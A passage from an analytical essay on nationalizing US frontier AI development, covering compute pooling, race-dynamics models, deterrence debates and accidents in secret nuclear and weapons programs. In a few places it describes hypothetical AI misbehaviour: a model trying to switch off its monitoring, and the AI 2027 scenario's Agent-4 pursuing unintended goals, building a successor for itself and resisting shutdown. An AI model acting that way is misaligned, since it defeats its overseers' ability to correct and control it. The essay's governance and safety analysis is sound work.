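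speed of discovery = √(research labor × compute for experiments)

Cotra estimates that AI would have to make the discovery of better algorithms two to three times faster to double the overall pace of progress. If the compute available for experiments stayed the same, that would require four to nine times as much research labor. Today the required increase may be closer to tenfold, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

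As a rough estimate from the same formula, if the government multiplied experiment compute by 4.5 and labor stayed the same, discovery would be about 2.1 times as fast (the square root of 4.5). In a year, algorithms would improve about 14-fold instead of 3.5-fold, a fourfold gain. Added to the gain from the larger training run, that is worth roughly a year of overall progress by the end of the first year, instead of half a year. This probably overstates the gain because it ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

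If AI did nearly all of the research, the project could also use its extra chips to run 4.5 times as many AI researchers. In the formula, discovery would then speed up by the full factor of 4.5. That is close to an upper limit, because copies of the same model would often pursue the same idea, and some experiments have to wait for others.

Faster research also makes a fixed hardware advantage less valuable. If effective compute grew at twice its former pace, ordinary progress would take a little over three months, instead of six and a half, to match a 4.5-fold increase in chips. A rival with fewer chips but better AI researchers could catch up sooner.

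OpenAI's data suggests a smaller effect than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

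The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff. By Cotra's formula, losing that much compute would slow research by 16 percent, and losing that many staff would slow it by 23 percent. The answers imply that agents were making research only about 20 to 30 percent faster. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may find it hard to imagine working without agents, but the gap between this figure and METR's is large.

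Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam found that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task models complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data showed, and 41 times longer than Google's. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and thinks AI could be improving itself with little human help in less than a year. If Mowshowitz is right, whoever holds the most compute at that point might gain far more than a year. The evidence so far supports a smaller multiplier, but it comes from a period in which people still directed most of the work.

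### The case that consolidation would slow progress

Berg and Ho assumed ample investment and political support, so their estimate leaves out ways a state project might perform worse than the companies it replaced. Critics of nationalization expect bureaucracy, resignations and the loss of competition to offset much of the gain.

Bureaucracy would do the most harm where work has to happen in sequence. If a project needed six trial runs before its main one, and each waited three weeks for an official's approval, the approvals alone would take 18 weeks. Officials could also choose the wrong technology for political reasons, as with DeepSeek's failed training runs on Huawei's chips.

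The effect of resignations depends on who leaves. In Cotra's formula, losing a tenth of an evenly skilled staff slows discovery by only 5 percent. But the formula treats all labor as interchangeable, so it would badly understate the loss if those who left included the few people jhallard thinks a new model depends on.

Comparing today's developers gives some support to the view that talent matters more than chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities in November 2026. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic was using only about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI and three-quarters as much as Google DeepMind. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic has probably added a lot of compute since then. Still, differences in how well developers use their chips seem large enough to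 offset a good part of a 4.5-fold increase in compute.

Competition helps the industry discover which methods work. Five developers can try five approaches, and the others can copy whichever succeeds. A single project might drop four of those approaches before learning which was best. Supporters of consolidation can answer that competitors waste compute by repeating each other's experiments and keeping their results secret. If its managers chose to, a state project could share every developer's best methods with all of its researchers and still run several teams.

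Even a modest slowdown would eventually cancel a one-time gain. If a state project started a year ahead but progressed a quarter more slowly than the companies would have, its advantage would disappear after four years, or after two if it progressed at half their speed. Lost investment would have the same effect. If fear of further seizures cut the growth of compute from 3.4-fold to twofold a year, the project would have less compute after three years than the leading company would have had without any seizure. A government might accept those losses if it expected the race to end within a year, but it would do better to leave the companies alone if it expected a long race.

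### Why the size of the step matters for safety

Developers can use each new model to find problems before they build a stronger one. Suppose a model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor sometimes tries to switch off its monitoring, but does it clumsily. Its developer can study the behavior and fix the training method. If the developer had gone straight to 4.5 times the compute, the first model to try this might have been good at it.

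For this reason, developers' safety policies have tied new tests to increases in effective compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists the intervals three companies had set. The last column below is based on effective compute growing 16-fold a year.

| Developer | Increase that triggers new tests | Intervals within a 4.5-fold step | Usual time between tests |
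|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold | Two | 3 months |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | One | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold | None | 8 months |

These figures date from September 2025, and companies often revise their policies. Anthropic adopted a new version in July 2026. The intervals are still a useful measure of how far developers once thought they could safely go without new tests. A 4.5-fold step exceeds two of the three intervals, and would reach the third, which is sixfold, within three months if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year. If the project could use only half of its pool for training, the step would be 2.25-fold and would exceed only OpenAI's interval.

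AI-accelerated research has a similar effect without any seizure. If effective compute grows at twice its former pace, each interval passes in half the time, so OpenAI's twofold interval would pass in about six weeks. Anthropic's July policy sets a threshold for such acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In early November the company told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. But as Cotra describes the policy, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing research and not from more compute, so a jump caused by consolidation alone would not count.

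A state project could avoid an untested jump in capability with modest extra time or compute. It could train and test an intermediate model at twice the previous compute, or pause the main run at set points for testing. An unfinished model may behave differently from a finished one, but testing it is much better than waiting until the end. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project report on its models at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list agreed in advance. These reports would reveal some surprises that a compute threshold alone would miss, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have. Each pause would use up some of the time the government seized the chips to gain.

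## Whether one state project would race less or more

A state project with no domestic competitor could stop a training run for safety tests without being overtaken at home. It would still face competition from China, and Chinese officials might respond to an American project by starting their own. Consolidation would therefore end the domestic race but might intensify the race with China. There is no real case to study, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, strategic arguments, written scenarios and simulation games. Scenarios and games can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely.

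### A model of cautious and reckless teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit called µ (mu). Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its final score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

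Unlike a neutral observer, teams also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The limit µ reflects how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team that abandons all precautions gains one point. If µ is 2, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is two points.

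Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a better chance of beating its rivals, but it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, that happens one time in n. The two effects balance when:

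safety × enmity ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so safety = µ ÷ (enmity × n)

Safety cannot exceed 1. It falls as teams are added, because a team that will probably lose has less to lose by being reckless.

With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, while two teams would take every precaution. The formulas for the other cases give higher risks.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster, five teams | Risk of disaster, two teams |
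|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60 percent | 0 percent |
| Only their own | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| Everyone's | 67 percent | 42 percent |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk here because a leader that sees a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would lower the risk from 70 to 40 percent.

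Having fewer teams does not always make the race safer, though. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. When µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 1 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But merging the American developers would still leave China as a competitor, and two governments that fear domination might be more hostile to each other than companies competing for customers. Suppose µ is 2 and all capabilities are public. Five teams with an enmity of 0.3 face a 31 percent risk. Reducing them to two would cut the risk to 14 percent if enmity stayed the same. If enmity rose above about 0.7, the two teams would be more dangerous than the original five, and at an enmity of 1 the risk would be 42 percent.

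Every team in the model also has the same range of capability, so a merged project gets no benefit from its extra compute. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot pause, learn from a failed test, sign an agreement or submit to regulation. The model supports consolidation if hostility between the remaining projects stays low, but it cannot be used to predict whether hostility would stay low.

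### Aschenbrenner's case for one project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that only a state project would have both the lead and the authority to slow down.

Suppose three American companies are a month apart and China is a year behind them. A company that stops for three months to investigate a warning sign falls behind both domestic rivals. A single American project could stop for three months and still be nine months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls this choosing to "spend some of our lead", and he doubts that competing companies could coordinate such a pause.

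Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and thinks ordinary rulemaking would be too slow to keep up, although regulators could in theory order all three companies to stop. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone would need the authority to make that decision immediately and bear the consequences.

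He also argues that no CEO should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence, which he expects to make the existing American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. Courts, laws and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, but he says AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. His safety argument also depends on the government's ability to secure the models, because if a rival stole one, the project would have no lead to use for safety work.

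Aschenbrenner wants the project to win the race and end it. He proposes that the democracies make a pact like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime deal under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence offensively against them.

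In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also prefers an allied partnership with companies, arguing that it could be less adversarial than a purely national project. His plan would begin with a pilot project and eventually include agreements with adversaries.

Aschenbrenner does not think a state project requires literal nationalization, and expects something more like a joint venture between companies and the government. He is confident that startups would be worse than the government, but not that the government would be competent. His safety argument also depends on officials using their lead to be more cautious. If they used it to get even further ahead, the merger would remove domestic competition without slowing the project.

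### How China might respond

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, agree that pooling compute might enlarge the American lead and that a larger lead would reduce the pressure to race. But they expect that China would probably respond by speeding up its own development and trying harder to steal American models.

China could gain proportionally more compute from consolidation than the United States. An American pool of the size Berg and Ho had in mind would multiply the leading developer's compute by about 4.5. If China's largest developer has a fifth of the country's chips, pooling all of them would multiply its compute by five, and the American advantage would shrink slightly. If that developer already has half, its compute would only double, and the American advantage would more than double. Either way, the American pool would have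 almost four times as much compute as the Chinese one, based on the estimates for the end of 2025.

Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons why the lead might not grow. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition could slow the American project, and China could try to slow it too, for example by blockading Taiwan. They also point out that a government that had justified consolidation as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. I think this last point is their best reply to Aschenbrenner, because it applies even if the project builds a large lead.

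Domestic competition may also be less harmful than he assumes. Companies have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could restrain the racing that remains. Teams inside a single state project might also still compete with one another.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They say they could be wrong about racing if China lacks the compute to respond, or if regulators fail to restrain several American companies.

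Critics of their argument reply that every extra project is another chance to build a dangerous system. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 23 percent with five projects and 10 percent with two. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of merging, since developers use similar methods and might make the same mistake. The benefit would also disappear if a more intense international race raised the risk from each of the two projects to 12 percent.

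Another reply is that a slow, bureaucratic project might be good because it would give the world longer to prepare for dangerous AI, but this helps only if China slows down too. Critics also note that the answer depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a greater risk of abuse of power in return for a small reduction in racing.

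### Whether a race for dominance defeats itself

The usual argument for racing is that the first country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise and argue that it makes the race irrational. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centers and fabs, hoping to keep the war limited.

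The same premise makes losing control of the AI more dangerous. A system able to defeat any army could also destroy the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only extremely rapid progress could give one country such an advantage, and that such progress would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the project avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of it could threaten democracy at home.

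They see a serious risk of war unless China misses the importance of superintelligence, fails to notice how far the project has come, or believes that it can still win. In the last case the race would have to be close, so the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the situation to a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

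| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should also hold back when:

10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

With these numbers, an 11 percent chance that the rival will cooperate is enough to make restraint the better choice. But the numbers are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the required chance would be 50 percent. If a state valued victory more than mutual restraint, it would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

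The main objection is that a frightened government might race even if it understood the danger. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally catastrophic, a government concerned only with national survival would go ahead.

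If inspections cut the Chinese probability to 5 percent, the same government would hold back. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but this looks optimistic because leading developers use largely the same chips to serve customers and build new models.

Later work gives some support to the idea that restraint could serve states' own interests. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American state project meant to beat China could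 push China into racing.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how rivals might stop a country's bid for an AI monopoly. They would sabotage any project that threatened to give it a decisive advantage, and fear of sabotage could deter countries from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state project that pooled a country's compute would be an obvious target, particularly if it moved the chips to one place.

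Barnett and Scher (2025) object in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a standoff would be stable only if countries could see and damage one another's projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough to let in foreign governments. Large clusters of chips are fairly visible today, but projects could become harder to detect if developers needed fewer chips. Putting a government project under military protection would also weaken the deterrent by making sabotage harder.

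It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might fail, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if its rival were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, just as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

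Barnett and Scher also compare the risks of a US national project with those of continued private development under light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They expect a national project to lower the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors, but to raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. The ratings are their own judgments, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt. If the ratings are even roughly right, though, a government could not count on consolidation alone to make its AI easier to control.

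### Consolidation in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes consolidation in both the United States and China. Its main companies include OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and DeepCent, its leading Chinese rival.

In the scenario, China is falling behind in 2026 because it lacks compute, so it consolidates by sending every new AI chip it makes or smuggles to a single Centralized Development Zone. The zone has millions of GPUs and 10 percent of the world's AI compute, about as much as one leading American company. China's actual share is similar, but its companies still hold much of that compute separately, and Beijing has announced no such zone.

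In the *AI 2027* scenario, American officials discuss nationalizing the data centers of OpenBrain's domestic competitors in August 2027. OpenBrain then finds evidence that its best model, Agent-4, has goals its developers did not intend. A committee of government officials and executives must decide whether to keep going, and the scenario has two endings, one for each choice.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, and humanity eventually dies out. In the slowdown ending, the United States centralizes its compute and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain. The company shuts down Agent-4 and switches to models whose reasoning people can read, which makes unwanted goals easier to catch.

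AI 2027's slowdown ending depicts Aschenbrenner's hope that a country with pooled compute could have room for some caution. But the ending also includes outside oversight and a decision to slow down, so readers cannot tell whether pooling the compute made the difference. In the race ending, government officials also sit on the committee that votes six to four for the course that leads to disaster, and one switched vote would have produced a tie.

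A variation published in 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, changes two of the assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The smaller lead strengthens the case for merging, since OpenBrain could hardly pause alone. Agent-4's resistance also gives the government less reason to wait, because if it took over late, it might already be unable to control the AI.

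The AI 2027 team does not expect full nationalization. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that the government will instead control AI companies closely, as it does uranium miners.

### What players did in 43 crisis games

Unlike written scenarios, simulation games let people react to one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They recruited researchers, spied on one another, negotiated and tried to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. A team that deployed such a system usually rolled dice to see whether it was safe. If several teams deployed one, each rolled separately, and a single failure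 could ruin the outcome for everyone.

The results give some support to consolidation. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves, and cooperation usually came only when a government nationalized the companies or partnered with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that nationalization, especially alongside an international agreement, was the most effective way to solve the coordination problem and gave players their best chance of success.

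But consolidation did not end the rivalry between countries. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for compute led China to invade Taiwan and take TSMC's factories. Players in a few games agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but they often broke these agreements.

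No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This is the games' most troubling result for Aschenbrenner's case, which relies on a leader being willing to wait.

The games are weak evidence about real governments, partly because the rules produced some of the results. An American team that wanted to nationalize a company had to pass extra tests representing opposition in Congress or the courts, which helps explain why nationalization was easier for China. The same three people helped design the games, ran them and identified the patterns afterwards, and they had written records of only 17 sessions. Many players were Westerners guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. The players also had no real country at stake, which may have made them more willing to gamble near the end.

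Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the failure to delay. At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, and many already knew about the risks. If people like these would not stop once they were close to winning, a government should decide before it takes the compute what would make its project pause and who could enforce the pause.

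## Safety practice inside secret state programs

Governments have run dangerous technical programs in secret, and the accident records show how officials behaved when safety conflicted with secrecy or speed. Some of these accidents might have happened in open programs too, so blaming secrecy for any of them requires a comparison with such programs. The sample is also skewed, because historians know little about programs that remain classified. The last column of the table is my own judgment.

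| Failure | Direct cause | What secrecy added | Could an open program have had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, wartime near miss | Workers handled uranium without knowing that it could start a chain reaction | Kept the danger from the workers | Unlikely |
| Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946 | Experts did risky experiments by hand | Little | Yes |
| Hanford, 1949 | Officials released radioactive iodine on purpose | Hid the release for 36 years | Not without warning people |
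| Kyshtym, 1957 | A waste tank lost its cooling | Left villagers uninformed | Yes |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Reportedly a missing air filter at a weapons plant | Misled doctors and patients | The program was illegal and needed secrecy to exist |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Flawed control rods and an improvised test | Kept earlier lessons from operators | Possibly |

### Workers who did not know the danger

During the Manhattan Project, the Army told people only what they needed to know for their own jobs, a practice called compartmentalization. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, but most did not know what the uranium was for.

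When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If the uranium is small in quantity or thinly spread, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. If enough uranium is in one place, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction grows. In a factory, this would likely cause a lethal burst of radiation rather than a nuclear explosion.

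The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalled how close Oak Ridge came to a nuclear accident. The plant kept getting its uranium measurements wrong, so his colleague Emilio Segrè asked to visit. The Army at first refused because it didn't want information to leave Los Alamos. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. Feynman put the dangerous amount in water at about a hundredth of the officers' figure.

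Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe limits for uranium, and Feynman took them to Oak Ridge, where he found boxes of it stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. Engineers at the plant then learned to do the calculations and designed a new building so that no single stuck valve would cause an accident. Feynman pointed at a symbol on the drawings, mainly to find out whether it was a valve, and the engineers traced the pipes and discovered that they had missed one.

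Feynman told this story decades later, and for laughs, so he may have embellished some details. But secrecy was clearly the main cause of the danger, since people at Los Alamos had the knowledge that Oak Ridge needed. Compartmentalization also slowed the work. Feynman took over a group of young engineers who had finished three problems in nine months, running calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, he recalled, they finished nine problems in three months.

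A state AI project could easily repeat this mistake. The people testing a model for dangerous behavior might lack clearance to learn how their colleagues had trained it. The export order of June 2026 barred even Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who worked on safety, from the company's two best models.

### Two deaths among experts

Scientists at Los Alamos knew the physics, but two of them still died in accidents with plutonium. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium sphere to see how close it would come to a chain reaction when he dropped one onto it. He died 25 days later. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* describes how, on May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over a plutonium core by hand when the shell slipped and started a chain reaction. He stopped the reaction by knocking the shell away,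 but died nine days later.

Neither wartime haste nor secrecy explains the accidents well. Japan had agreed to surrender a week before Daghlian's accident. Slotin was demonstrating to a colleague who planned to do similar experiments, and almost everyone else in the room understood the danger.

In *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents*, Malenfant (1996) reviewed the cases for Los Alamos as if they were modern incidents and found management negligent. Two experiments in 1945 had already produced much larger bursts of radiation than intended. Daghlian's death led to a rule against working alone, but managers still did not require written plans or effective safety devices.

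Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room with Slotin, explained the failure in a memo a week later. Slotin had nominally followed the existing rules, and the others present had known enough to object but had said nothing. Schreiber proposed sending the plan for each new experiment to several people, any one of whom could veto it. He also wanted observers whose job was to stop anything they considered hazardous. He added that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job.

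The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand and did not resume them until it had built a facility to run them by remote control. An open university laboratory of the 1940s might have been just as careless, though outside inspectors could have noticed the bad habits sooner.

### Danger to people outside the fence

On December 3, 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium site deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine. (A curie is a measure of radioactivity.) The Air Force wanted to practice detecting the gases that Soviet plutonium plants would give off. Hanford normally let used reactor fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium, but for this test the operators waited only 16 days.

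Half of this form of iodine decays every eight days, so 1/4 remains after 16 days and 1/4,096 after 96 days. Waiting 16 days instead of 96 therefore left about a thousand times as much iodine in the fuel. The operators also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust, so the same fuel released roughly ten thousand times as much iodine.

ACHRE, a committee that President Clinton appointed to investigate government radiation experiments, found that the operators went ahead in unsuitable weather and that the plume hung over the area for days. Readings on plants reached 400 times the long-term level then considered permissible. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by the congressional audit agency GAO, put the total release at almost 28,000 curies of radioactive material. The neighbors received no warning and learned of the release in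 1986, after activists had pressed the Department of Energy to hand over 19,000 pages of documents.

ACHRE judged the health effects to be quite limited, partly through luck. The planners did not yet know that people, especially children, would take in most of the iodine through milk. Hanford's manager reported that his safety staff would resist doing it again.

A private company would have had no reason to run this test, and an open program would have had to warn the farmers. But Hanford released far more iodine in the rush to make plutonium than in the secret experiment, nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took charge in 1947, and its advisers concluded that the country could no longer justify wartime levels of risk. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen a thousandfold from their wartime peak. Hanford was still secret and state-owned, so officials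 could make such a program much safer once they stopped racing.

Secrecy blocked some ordinary precautions. During the war DuPont, which ran Hanford, proposed a practice evacuation, but General Groves refused because it would have broken the project's security. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist, disguised as an Agriculture Department expert, around local farms. He secretly measured the iodine in the animals' thyroids while the agents distracted the farmers.

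Soviet officials told their public even less. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste dried out and heated up until its salts exploded. About 2 million curies of radioactivity drifted across the countryside. Officials began evacuating the nearest villages about a week later and eventually moved some 10,000 people, most of whom never heard the real reason. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989.

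Bad maintenance could have destroyed such a tank in any country. Less than two weeks later, a plutonium reactor at Windscale caught fire in Britain, which was also rushing to build bombs. The British government kept the full inquiry report secret for three decades, but within days of the fire it publicly banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. Haste and weak engineering could cause an accident under either government, but only the British government told people how to protect themselves.

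At least 66 people died in Sverdlovsk in 1979 after anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory. A former official of the weapons program later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started work without it. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so officials could not warn the city without exposing the program. A state AI project would face a milder version of this conflict if its model attacked outside computers, because a useful warning might reveal what the project had built.

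### The flaw in Chernobyl's control rods

Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but it belonged to a Soviet nuclear establishment that concealed its institutes by using post-box numbers in place of names. Operators controlled the reactor by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core, which was 7 meters tall. A 4.5-meter graphite section hung below each absorber. When a rod was fully withdrawn, about 1.2 meters of water remained beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed this water out, the reaction in the lower core could briefly speed up. An emergency shutdown with nearly all the rods withdrawn could therefore cause a power surge.

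Engineers noticed the effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The following February, an official at the institute that had designed the reactor described it in a letter to several power stations. A translation published by the history website Forgotten Chernobyl shows Chernobyl's director among the addressees. The official called the effect "a known phenomenon" and included proposals to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods and to change the design. Safety advisers to the IAEA, the United Nations nuclear agency, reexamined the disaster in 1992 and reported that nobody had imposed the limit and that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

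The designers gave some warning of the flaw, but never in a form that operators could use. The operators also misunderstood a rule that might have saved them. After an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, new regulations required operators to shut down if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in the core. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to help them control how power was distributed in the core. The IAEA found that the staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

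During a test on April 26, 1986, the operators went below the limit. They probably did not know the exact figure, because the computer that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 meters from the control desk. When they could not reach the planned power level, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping. Feynman had warned the colonel at Oak Ridge about this problem with unexplained rules.

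Secrecy distorted the investigation of the Chernobyl accident. Soviet experts did not mention the flaw in the reactor's control rods when they presented their account in Vienna in 1986, and the IAEA's advisers emphasized the experts' criticism of the operators in their first report. In that report, the advisers also coined the term "safety culture" for the habits and attitudes that make people at every level put safety first. In their 1992 report, they put more weight on the reactor's design and the lack of an independent regulator.

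An American accident shows that this kind of failure can happen without secrecy. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a privately owned reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it did not. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the core melted. But after this accident, a presidential commission published its findings within seven months, and the industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants.

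### What the successful programs had

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air and start a fire that would consume the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon found that this was almost certainly impossible.

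For a nuclear explosion to ignite the atmosphere, fusion would have to heat the surrounding air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. A 1946 Los Alamos report compared the two rates across a range of temperatures and found the losses were always larger. This is the most encouraging case for a state AI project, because scientists raised an extreme risk early and investigated it in complete secrecy before the first test. Their work depended on open discussion inside the project, which Oppenheimer defended against the Army's preference for compartmentalization.

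But nobody outside the project checked the answer, and in 1954 the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. Its scientists expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would stay inert. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The US naval reactor program has a much longer record. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 to build reactors for submarines, and much of its work is still classified. NASA (2003), which studied the program as a model for human spaceflight, counted 210 nuclear-powered ships and more than 5,400 years of reactor operation. The Navy has reported no reactor accident. When an event has never happened, statisticians often estimate an upper limit for its rate by dividing three by the number of trials. By that rule, the program's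 accident rate is probably below one in 1,800 reactor-years.

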